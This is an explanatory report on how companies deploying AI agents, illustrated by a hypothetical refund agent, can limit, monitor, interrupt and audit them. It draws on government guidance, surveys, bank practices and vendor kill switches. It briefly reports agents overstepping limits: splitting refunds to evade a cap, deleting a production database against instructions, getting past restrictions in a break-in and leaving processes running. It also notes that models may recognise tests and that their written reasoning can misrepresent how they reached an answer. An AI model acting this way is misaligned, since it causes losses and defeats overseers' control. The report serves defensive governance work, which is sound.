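| Validated deployment | Testing matches the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work | Decide how much autonomy to grant and when to reduce it | Build the tests; outside evaluators check the results |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand attacks and recover from them | Test its own tools, connections and suppliers | Attack the model and the agent in tests |
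| Multi-agent stability | Agents don't spread or amplify one another's failures | Test agents together, even if each is safe alone | Set rules for delegating work and sharing information |
| Runtime assurance | The agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it | Separate sessions and control what the agent remembers | Build memory that people can restore to an earlier state |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent | Decide what should trigger each response | Build controls that the agent can't change |
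| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | Choose which decisions to flag to users | Build clear explanations of the agent's steps |
| Human oversight | People decide at set points | Choose which actions need review | Build the pause and the review screen |

In most rows of the table, the deployer sets up something that another company has built. For example, a shop can decide that its agent should pause when a refund looks suspicious, but it needs a harness that can pause the agent. Deployers can therefore also use the table as a list of questions for their suppliers.

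The companion report makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing what it has done. That may be the deployer, the platform or both. If the contract doesn't say who must reverse the agent's actions, the shop and its supplier may each expect the other to recover the money.

The agencies want companies to have an internal policy that sets out who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They describe a case in which several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered records make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. Naming an owner means one person can switch the agents off while others investigate, though it won't help them identify the agent at fault.

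The ten principles don't cover retiring an agent. A refund agent that a shop deploys for the Christmas rush could still have a working credential in March. The agencies' advice to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed helps with this problem.

### Testing without a pass mark

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases. The company first gives the agent little access and supervises it closely, then expands or reduces its freedom according to how it performs. A shop might first have the agent draft refunds for staff to send, then let it send small ones itself.

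The agencies don't say how good the results must be before a company moves to the next phase. A shop would need about 3,000 correct refunds in a row to conclude, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, and someone would have to check all of them. Even then, the result would cover only honest mistakes.

The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter test results, that tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This is awkward for their recommendation that companies use continuous evaluation to decide how much autonomy to give an agent. They therefore advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that follows this advice will lose some of the savings it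 bought the agent for.

Deployers can still test the parts they control. The companion report suggests simulating the failure or compromise of the tools an agent depends on. The October practices recommend having both people and AI attack the controls before a company relies on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes an accompanying warning to use AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began as a test, illustrates the risk.

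### Monitoring and approval

In the May guidance, the agencies ask companies to monitor an agent's tool calls, memory, permission changes and internal reasoning as well as its final output. A company that rents its model from a lab can't fully comply, because it sees only the reasoning the lab provides. The agencies concede that full logs are often huge and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

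A company's own records of account activity may be more useful. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the October practices for listing four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) and omitting identity. A deployed agent uses accounts and access tokens to reach other systems, and those systems keep records that the agent doesn't write. The argument seems right, though security companies have an interest in making it.

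How long a company keeps those records also matters. The same article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that it went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would no longer have had any from the day of the incident.

The agencies insist that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when the agent needs human approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, lists four triggers for approval in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. Emailing a gift card to a stranger would count as irreversible, even if the amount is small, because the recipient can spend it within minutes.

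The companion report acknowledges that having people approve every action is already hard to sustain, which fits the evidence that reviewers become less careful with experience. It cites Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

The agencies suggest using several agents to approve actions of moderate importance, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Using several agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of bad refunds independently, only 1 per cent will get past both. If they run on the same model and are fooled by the same false claims, the full 10 per cent could get past both. The October practices are more careful about this, recommending that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from a different family cross-check them.

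### After an agent has gone wrong

Suppose the shop discovers that its agent has been splitting large refunds to get around the $100 cap. Under the October practices, as the National Law Review summarises them, the shop would stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials they had used. It would keep the logs, including requests the system refused, and look for anything the agent had left running. Before restarting, it would rebuild the agent from a version known to be sound and replay the incident to confirm the new controls catch it. Senior managers would then have to accept the remaining risk, and the shop would tell anyone the agent had affected.

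The replay is the most valuable step because it lets the company see whether a claimed repair works, but it has the same limit as Anthropic's check of its new monitors against its own past incidents.

Some of the advice doesn't fit companies that deploy a lab's agents. CISA said the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. One practice is to preserve the model's weights for investigators, but a lab's customers don't have the weights.

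The definition of an incident is also narrow. The document uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order made this the US government's term for AI. An incident has to involve significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent splitting refunds on its own initiative could count, but not if it does so because of a forged note on the order, even though the shop loses the same money. Staff often won't know the cause when they first spot the refunds, so a deployer would do better with one procedure for both cases.

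NIST intends to write more guidance for ordinary companies. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended harm.

The plans follow a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concern that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Cancelling its credentials may work better. Participants also wanted contracts to give more detail on suppliers' responsibilities and when suppliers must report an incident. Customers have good reason to ask for a deadline, since Australia learned of the access to its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

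### What European law will require

Everything described so far is voluntary. The National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in court.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that deploy "high-risk" systems. The category depends on what the system is used for, whether or not it is an agent. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but not processing refunds, so most customer service agents will fall outside these duties.

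Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if it presents a serious risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace.

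Article 14 also requires providers to design the system so that people can override it or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer supplies a person who knows when to intervene. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer.

A company that deploys a general-purpose agent can take on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's, without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if the company changes the intended purpose of a system not classed as high-risk to a high-risk one. A shop that bought a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants could be in this position.

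These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to a company that uses an agent in hiring.

### Old principles and new ones

Casper and Mindermann report that the ten principles differ considerably in maturity. Those from established security engineering have more ready-made tools. Least privilege is the clearest example, and authorities in Singapore, the United States and China all recommend it for agents. Identity and logging also build on systems that companies already use for staff and software. These controls are easier to trust because they mostly don't depend on the model's judgement.

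Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles. Agents that are safe individually can still fail together. Suppose a warehouse agent marks a jacket as returned whenever the shop has issued a refund, and a refund agent issues a refund whenever the jacket is marked as returned. A false entry by either agent could set off the other, and neither would have broken a rule. Developers have proposed limits on how many agents can run at once and how far they can delegate, but deployers have no standard test for whether a group of agents is stable. The security of tools from outside suppliers is also unsettled.

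European, American and Chinese documents all call for AI systems that people can understand, but the methods for achieving this are much less established. The companion report cites research by Anthropic showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Nearly everyone also requires human oversight, but nobody has settled how to keep reviewers attentive. A deployer shouldn't assume that a control works well just because many governments ask for it.

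The companion report also limits the ten principles to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It leaves out the wider risk from agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals.

### Agreement and effectiveness

The companion report treats a practice as a sign of convergence when several organisations have adopted or recommended it, and describes its findings as exploratory. This is a reasonable way to survey a new field, but it can't measure how much harm the practices prevent.

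The sources also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. The companion report drew its list of hazards partly from the May guidance, and many of its examples are the labs' own descriptions of their products, including the Claude Code sandbox and Codex's default network block. A lab that follows the resulting advice is therefore partly following practices it described itself.

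The examples in the guidance don't measure results either. The scenarios from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are hypothetical. Singapore's regulator applied its framework to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and recommended placing the kill switch on a separate system that the agent can't alter. This shows how a company could apply the framework, but doesn't compare losses with and without it. The October practices have a firmer basis in one respect. According to ExecutiveGov, they draw on the experience of NIST's AI centre in running secure tests of frontier models, though that work differs from running a refund desk.

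Expert agreement deserves more weight when a safeguard works by a simple mechanism than when it depends on something like how often a tired employee will notice a bad request. No trial is needed to show that an agent without access to the customer list can't export it, though it is still worth checking that the access is gone.

NIST's March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment drew on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies (NIST, 2026). A retailer with 20 similar refund desks could run a useful field study by introducing an approval rule at ten randomly chosen desks and comparing wrong payments, delays and complaints with those at the other ten.

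## What companies actually do when they deploy agents

Until someone runs studies like that, most of the evidence on how companies manage their agents comes from surveys. These show fairly clearly that large companies are using more agents, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the companies control those agents, partly because their questions differ.

### How widely companies use agents

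The best-documented figures on adoption come from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of the 595 who worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22 per cent. The survey's definition of agents excluded ordinary chatbots.

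The 13-point rise is probably real, since the margin of error on the 40 per cent would be about 4 points either way in a random sample of 595 people. But the figure is a share of respondents, not companies, and several respondents may work for the same company. A company also counts if it is scaling agents in only one department. No more than about 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling agents in any one business function, so many of these companies may have agents in the IT department but none handling refunds.

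About 72 per cent of the respondents who described their own use of AI at work were executives or senior managers. They should know whether their company is spending more on agents, but they may not know whose login an agent uses.

Workers report a similar trend. BCG, another consulting firm, surveyed nearly 12,000 workers in 14 countries and regions. According to the business site Inc. Russia, 30 per cent of them already had agentic tools built into their work, more than twice the share a year earlier.

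### What companies say about their controls

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes a separate survey of about 500 organisations, run from December 2025 to January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas, so they were better placed to describe controls. McKinsey scored each organisation from level one (basic practices) to level four (a comprehensive programme). The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, but only about a third of organisations reached level three or higher for their control of agents.

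McKinsey based the scores on respondents' own answers, so a company with a written rule against shared logins could score well even if its refund agent uses a shared login. The survey ended six months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and some companies may have tightened their controls since.

BCG's estimate is much lower. *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value* (Gibson, 2026) reports from the launch of BCG's Applied AI Index that 5 per cent of companies have the controls that agents need. BCG lists six: limits on memory and data access, a human in the loop, testing and shut-off, control of interfaces, clear ownership, and security and audit. If BCG counted only companies with all six, it would exclude a company that had never tested its shut-off, though McKinsey might still put that company at level three.

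BCG's 5 per cent and McKinsey's 40 per cent come from different samples and use different definitions, so the 35-point gap between them is not an estimate of the share of large companies that run agents without proper controls.

In January, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals what they do when an agent acts outside its job. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 11 per cent block the action automatically, 38 per cent hold it until a person approves it, and 24 per cent only log it. At the refund desk, blocking or holding the action would keep the money in the account, while only logging it would leave finance to find the payment later.

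Even those answers depend on the company being able to tell when an agent has overstepped. PYMNTS points out that when an agent pays a supplier twice, it uses a genuine login, so security software registers an authorised user doing an authorised task.

Companies also seem to have become warier over the summer. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were building towards this within a year. In August, 56 per cent said so.

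OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face came between the two results and may well explain some of the fall. A different mix of respondents could also explain some of it. The figure combines companies that already allow such changes with companies that only plan to, and dropping a plan is easier than withdrawing a permission people rely on, so actual practice may have changed less than the headline figure.

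### Surveys from companies that sell the remedy

Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software and so has a commercial interest in showing a need for it. In the survey, 87 per cent of respondents said their organisation encouraged the use of agents, made up of 47 per cent with controls in place and 40 per cent whose controls were still developing. About 46 per cent of the organisations that encouraged agents therefore had not finished building their controls. Because the same people answered both parts, this compares adoption with control better than figures from separate surveys would.

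Nearly half of OneTrust's respondents also said an AI system had taken an unapproved action at least once in the past year. In McKinsey's trust survey, about 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI-related incident. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. An agent that emails a customer without sign-off has taken an unapproved action, but few managers would call that an incident. OneTrust's survey is also more recent, and a high number helps the company sell its software. Neither survey counted how many actions the agents took, so neither figure is a failure rate.

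The accounting and consulting firm EY also found gaps. Its *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight, and that 45 per cent of technology executives had confirmed or suspected a leak of sensitive data in the past year. *The velocity paradox* gives the sample as 500 US technology leaders. But EY defines "autonomous AI" as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, and executives who applied that definition would not have been thinking of an agent that only handles refunds.

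Sponsors can influence a survey's result by choosing the questions, the respondents and the headline numbers. A sponsor that sells controls benefits if the gap looks wide. Self-reporting can bias results the other way, because managers have reason to say that their own department is in order, but the two biases may not cancel out. About three-quarters of OneTrust's respondents were confident in their ability to carry out governance tasks, yet only 5 per cent said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system.

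The table compares the main results. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) sells IT services, and its figures come from *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav.

| Sponsor and its business | Who answered | Adoption | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, consulting | 595 people at large companies | 40% scaling agents | No comparable figure |
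| McKinsey, consulting | About 500 organisations | No comparable figure | About a third at level three or higher for agents |
| BCG, consulting | Companies across industries | 42% expect to run autonomous agents | 5% have the relevant controls |
| Cloud Security Alliance, industry body | 418 IT and security professionals | No comparable figure | 11% block a straying agent automatically |
| TCS, IT services | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries | 9% use agents that can safely coordinate work across applications | 10% let agents decide in several functions without human approval |
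| OneTrust, governance software | Organisations, most of them using AI in at least one department | 87% encourage agents | 47% encourage them with controls in place |

McKinsey and BCG advise companies on AI, so they also have a commercial interest in the subject. But McKinsey publishes its sample sizes and much of its survey wording, so readers can judge what a figure means.

Audits would provide better evidence. An auditor who visited even 50 companies could list the agents running there, check whose credentials they used, read the logs and time how long staff took to stop an agent. The audit firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior leaders for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), but it measured how confident they were of passing an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days rather than what an audit would find. Anthropic's study of its customers' tool calls comes closest to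 observing actual practice, but it covers only one lab's customers.

Any such audit would start with a list of agents, because a company can't cancel the credentials of an agent it doesn't know about. Many companies may not have such a list. Microsoft reported in 2025 that when it first previewed its identity system for agents, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Microsoft, too, sells a product for the problem it describes, but some of OneTrust's respondents also admitted that they couldn't see where their organisation used agents.

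### How US banks reacted to Hugging Face

The most detailed account of companies changing their practice is a news story about large and mid-sized American banks, published in English as Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* and in Japanese as Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け*. After the attack, several banks set up teams to study how OpenAI's agents had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. The story relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, and some details come from only one source.

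| What banks are doing | Sources for it | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access and separating them from critical systems | Four | A mistaken or hijacked agent can damage less |
| Bringing agents into the bank's existing system for managing staff access | Two | Staff can trace an agent and withdraw its access |
| Keeping test environments apart from daily operations | Two | A failed test can't disrupt real accounts |
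| Limiting how long an agent runs and how much work it does | One | The agent stops even if nobody has noticed a problem |
| Keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach | At least one | An agent can't borrow a login or alter the evidence |
| Reviewing kill switches, including ways to find processes an agent has started | Four | A stop also covers the scripts an agent leaves running |
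| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime checks | One | The bank can switch an agent off and carry on working |

The time limit is the simplest of these measures and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A one-hour limit would have ended OpenAI's September run before staff stopped it.

Backup processes also make a kill switch more useful, because staff will hesitate to stop an agent if the work stops with it. If the shop's refund agent misbehaves on the busiest day of January and nobody else knows how to process returns, the manager may well leave it running. If two employees can take over with a spreadsheet, she can switch it off as soon as she suspects a problem.

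One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, which fits the evidence from the labs. The banks are still studying some problems, such as how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. According to the story, no bank has yet suffered an incident of this kind, so nobody has seen how the new controls perform in one.

Some banks limited their agents well before July. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described two kinds of agent at the bank BNY. One found weaknesses in the bank's software, wrote a fix and asked a manager to approve it. The other checked payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company information.

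Unlike most companies, banks have regulators, departments that manage access and long experience with employee theft. A small online shop has none of these, but it can still copy the time limit and cap daily refunds.

### Incidents at companies that use agents

Companies that deploy agents have published far less about their failures than OpenAI and Anthropic have. A shop that loses $18,000 to a faulty refund agent has little reason to announce it, so the few public cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, though they can show which control was missing.

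The best-known case is still Replit's, from July 2025. The coding agent deleted the production database (the live data that a business runs on), which its instructions forbade but its permissions allowed. If the agent had worked on a copy and had no credential for the live data, the same mistake would have destroyed only the copy. A recent backup that the agent couldn't touch would also have limited the damage. Separating test environments from daily operations, as the banks do, guards against the same failure.

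In 2026 several banks found that agents they hadn't deployed were accessing customer accounts. According to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*, which summarises reporting by Axios, customers had given outside agents their usernames and passwords. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer. Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and others began to block or restrict such agents.

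In this case, customers had no way to give an agent limited access to their accounts. A customer who wants help with a budget needs to let an agent read transactions, but giving it a password also lets it move money, and the bank can't tell whether the customer or the agent is using the account. The report doesn't establish that anyone lost money, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

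Blocking outside agents also shuts out those that do what their owners want. A read-only credential that the customer could cancel would deal with the budgeting case, but it would not show whether the customer had asked for a particular payment.

### What companies can buy

CrowdStrike, a large American security company, launched a kill switch for AI agents on 3 November, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called the safe use of agents "a massive market opportunity".

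CrowdStrike says the product can stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the corporate network. An authorised administrator has to trigger the stop, and the system records every action. CrowdStrike advertises that it can end an agent "where it runs", but at launch the product stopped agents at a gateway, a checkpoint for their traffic. The version that runs on the machine itself was due "soon". Until it arrives, a buyer should ask what happens to an agent whose traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.

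Requiring an administrator is sensible because a false alarm could halt useful work, but it means the switch works only as quickly as that person responds. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga has its own products to sell, but OpenAI's experience in June and July supports his argument.

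TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists alternatives from Straiker, JetStream Security, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and others. One, from Trust3 AI, can automatically stop an agent whose security score falls below a set level. This avoids waiting for a person to act, but the company has to choose the level. If the level is too high, the agent will keep stopping when nothing is wrong, and staff may turn the feature off.

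Microsoft's approach, announced in October, is to limit agents' permissions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, a feature that gives an agent only the authority an approved task needs and withdraws it when the task ends. Company policy can also prevent an agent from gaining authority that its user lacks. This would stop a junior clerk from using the finance team's agent to issue a refund that she couldn't issue herself.

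A companion feature estimates how risky an agent is as it works, using signals such as what it can access and whether its actions are drifting from what the user intended. The system can then restrict the agent in steps. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and tries to do something unrelated. The system takes away its power to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. If the risk keeps rising, the system can isolate the agent or stop it.

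A gradual response has an advantage over an off switch, because a false alarm disrupts less work. If one stopped a refund agent from making payments but let it keep looking up orders, staff would only have to make the payments. But the response depends on an estimate of risk, which can also be wrong. An agent that sends an ordinary $80 refund to the wrong customer may show no drift, because the action looks like its normal work. Least privilege does not eliminate risk either, as Help Net Security notes.

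The product may help most with finding agents. Microsoft says its tools can now discover 60 types of agent that run on employees' machines, including Claude Code and Codex, and can give them identities separate from those of the people using them. A company could test the discovery claim by installing a few agents without telling its security team and counting how many the tools find.

The claims about the products are fairly specific, which is enough for the first question of the yardstick. But neither CrowdStrike's announcement nor Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's features includes a failure rate, so buyers will have to find out for themselves how often the software misses an agent it should stop, and how often it stops one that was doing its job.

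### Where labs are ahead and where companies are

A lab knows far more about the model than the companies that deploy it do. It can monitor the model in ways customers can't, test it with thousands of attacks before release, and retrain it or hold it back if the results are bad. It also has specialists to do this work, whereas in McKinsey's trust survey nearly 60 per cent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. A shop that receives a new version of its model may not learn that it oversteps more often until a refund goes wrong.

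Companies know far more than labs do about the tasks their agents will perform, and they can keep those tasks narrow. Unlike an open-ended hacking test, a refund has a known procedure, a maximum amount and a short list of people who should receive money. If a case doesn't fit, the agent can pass it to an employee, so it doesn't need to keep trying for days.

Companies also have years of practice in deciding which employees may see the payroll or approve a payment, and the banks are now applying the same systems to agents. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes, by contrast, shared a credential. The difference arises partly because research staff change their experiments constantly, while a refund desk's work changes little from month to month.

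Many business processes also leave time to undo a mistake. A shop can hold refunds for a day, compare them with the warehouse's record of returns and cancel those that don't match. Anthropic had no such option once outside systems had run Claude's malicious package. Companies also lack it when an agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

A careful company may therefore control its refund agent better than a lab controls its research agents, even though the company understands the model much less. But it has to use these advantages. Giving the agent a narrow task doesn't help much if the agent also has the support team's login, which lets it do more than the task requires. The surveys suggest that many companies have adopted agents before finishing the controls.

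The advantages are weakest for coding agents, which 31 per cent of McKinsey's respondents at large companies say they are scaling. These agents do open-ended work that may bring them close to live systems. A company that gives one broad access faces much of the same problem as a lab, but without the lab's monitoring or staff.

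## What follows for a company deciding how much an agent may do

A shop that wants an agent to handle refunds has to decide how much to let it do, with no reliable figure for how often the model or most of the controls around it will fail. It could wait until the labs can show that their controls work. It could rely on the vendor's safeguards and contract. Or it could deploy the agent now and use its own systems to limit how much money and data the agent can reach.

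### Waiting for the labs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners partly support waiting, since they tell companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, says that not every task needs a language model.

The best argument for waiting is that a company can start a project later but can't undo some losses. Some of the labs' incidents took months to come to light, so a company that deploys today may be relying on a safeguard that has already failed without anyone noticing. A company that waits a year can choose among better-tested products and learn from other companies' mistakes.

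Waiting also costs money. If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and each takes an employee four minutes, refunds take about 667 hours of work a month. While the shop waits, it keeps paying employees for whatever part of that work an agent could do. It is also unclear when the wait would end, because no lab has said what failure rate it would have to demonstrate, and the models keep changing. A shop has a much better reason to wait than unease if it can name the evidence it lacks, such as an outside test of the exact product under repeated attack.

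Some companies can wait to deploy agents. A shop, for example, can process refunds by hand for another year. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that earns money from companies that go ahead, overstates the pressure when it claims that the market doesn't allow companies to step back from autonomy. But a company that waits still needs to limit what each login can do, because agents may get into its systems anyway. Employees use tools that nobody approved, and some bank customers have given their passwords to outside agents.

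### Relying on the vendor

OpenAI and Anthropic make the best case for relying on the vendor, though neither tells customers to rely on the vendor alone. They point out that customers get safeguards that the agents in their incidents lacked, and OpenAI's early experiments suggest these safeguards can make a large difference. The vendor also tests and monitors the model in ways that a small retailer couldn't.

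A good contract could add a financial incentive. *Agentic AI*, a note on contracts by the law firm Vorys, argues that agreements for agents should become more like service contracts, because an agent performs tasks on the customer's behalf. If the shop hired an outside firm to process refunds, it would expect that firm to pay for at least some of its mistakes.

The labs' standard terms offer very little of this. The vendor's safeguards also can't correct the shop's own permissions, and nobody has published how often those safeguards fail at a refund desk. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that relying on a model's good behaviour is like dealing with insider threats by hiring only nice people. It may lower the risk slightly, but he considers it negligent to rely on that alone.

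### Limiting the agent from outside

Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, argues that a company should deploy agents within limits it controls. It contrasts alignment, which is meant to make a model behave well, with containment, which limits the consequences when it doesn't. The two work together, but only containment gives a company controls that it owns and can show to others.

In ITPro, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, advises companies to put the limits in the systems an agent connects to. If those systems prevent an agent from deleting live data, it can't do so whatever its instructions say. Cognizant and NormCyber both have services to sell, but a shop can test its refund limit itself by sending its payment system a larger refund and checking whether the system rejects it.

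### From an unknown failure rate to a maximum loss

The expected loss from an agent is the chance that it misbehaves multiplied by the loss when it does. To keep the expected loss small, a company has to keep at least one of those numbers small.

A company can't put a dependable upper limit on the chance that its agent goes wrong. A long series of test runs without failures supports a limit for accidental errors on similar cases, but attackers adapt, models may recognise tests, and the next update may change the agent's behaviour. The company should therefore plan for the possibility that the agent goes wrong and that every action it takes is harmful until someone stops it.

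The size of the loss is easier to control. Permissions determine which actions are possible. For an agent that makes payments, the most it can lose is then:

maximum loss = r × t × c

Here r is the number of payments the system allows per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, and c is the cap on each payment. The company can subtract any payments it can reliably reverse.

The company can use this formula without knowing the model's failure rate, but the limits have to hold whatever the model does. A cap that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following them, which the company can't predict. *The Indemnification Gap* (2026), a post on the personal blog TianPan.co, similarly argues that when no person approves each action, only the agent's permissions limit the damage.

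The company then asks whether it could afford the maximum loss. If not, it can lower the cap, slow the agent down, find faults sooner or reserve that action for people. If it could afford the loss, it may deploy the agent without knowing how often the agent will fail. After a serious failure, it should keep the agent off until someone has found the cause, because it might survive one maximum loss but not one every month.

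Companies also limit employees' authority, though usually less tightly, because they have long experience of how people behave. Most clerks, for example, would ask a manager before making their tenth $5,000 refund in an hour. Evidence about a model's behaviour is useful for choosing between models and deciding how many cases to check, but it isn't strong enough to replace a limit on what the agent may do.

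### A hypothetical refund agent

Suppose the shop's payment system limits an agent to 60 refunds an hour, and staff take four hours to discover a fault and stop the agent. By then it could have made as many as 240 refunds.

| Limit on each refund | Refunds before the stop | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 240 | $24,000 |
| $5,000, the same as an employee's authority | 240 | $1.2 million |

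The model and the fault are the same in both rows. A better model would offset the higher limit only if it failed a fiftieth as often, and the shop would have no good way to confirm that it had found one.

The calculation works only if the payment system limits the agent to 60 refunds an hour. If 60 is just its usual pace, a faulty agent might make 600 an hour and lose $240,000 in four hours, even with the $100 cap. Someone also has to catch the fault within four hours. If it begins at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until six on Monday morning, the agent has 60 hours and can lose $360,000 even at 60 refunds an hour. The shop could prevent this by having the payment system cut off the agent every four hours unless an employee has checked its recent refunds.

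Holding each refund for a day would reduce the loss further. Staff who found the fault after four hours could cancel all 240 payments, but every honest customer would wait a day longer for their money.

### What the limits cost

The most common objection to tight limits is that they remove the benefit of having an agent. That is partly true if an employee checks every refund. Checking 10,000 refunds a month at two minutes each would take 333 hours, half the time it took to process them by hand.

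But suppose only 15 per cent of refunds are above the cap or unusual enough to need a check. That makes 1,500 checks, which take 50 hours. The shop still saves about 617 of its original 667 hours, not counting the cost of the agent and its upkeep.

The result depends on what the shop sells. A furniture shop with a $100 cap would have to send nearly every refund to an employee. It also makes fewer refunds, so it could allow six an hour with a cap of $1,000 and still lose at most $24,000 in four hours.

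A shop can also compare the savings from loosening a limit with the added risk. Suppose raising the cap from $100 to $200 would cut the share of refunds that need a check from 15 to 5 per cent. That would save about 33 hours of staff time a month, worth about $1,000 at $30 an hour. It would also add $24,000 to the maximum loss. If each failure cost the full extra $24,000, the higher cap would pay for itself only if failures happened less than once every two years. The shop can't measure that rate in advance, but its managers would know how rare failures must be to justify the higher cap.

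Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a law firm's summary of Singapore's official draft framework, says that companies should regularly audit approval points to check that they still reduce risk without limiting what the agent can do. It also acknowledges that a gradual rollout costs more.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as coding, where tight limits will block more of the useful work. Human checks also have limits, because at 1,500 cases a month employees would see about 70 every working day, enough for approval to become a habit. So refunds that employees approve also need an upper limit.

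### Which actions to allow

A company can sort an agent's actions by reversibility, meaning whether it can undo them fully and cheaply, and by reach, meaning how many people or systems they affect. For the refund agent, the result might look like this:

| | Affects one order or customer | Affects many customers or systems |
|---|---|---|
| The shop can undo it | **Let the agent act alone:** look up an order, draft a reply, make a refund under the cap that the shop holds for a day | **Require approval:** change a product's price, edit the returns page on the website |
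| The shop can't easily undo it | **Require approval:** email a gift card, make a refund above the cap, delete a customer's account | **Withhold:** export the customer list, delete order records |

The shop should also withhold any power to change the agent's own permissions or logs, even when someone could reverse the change.

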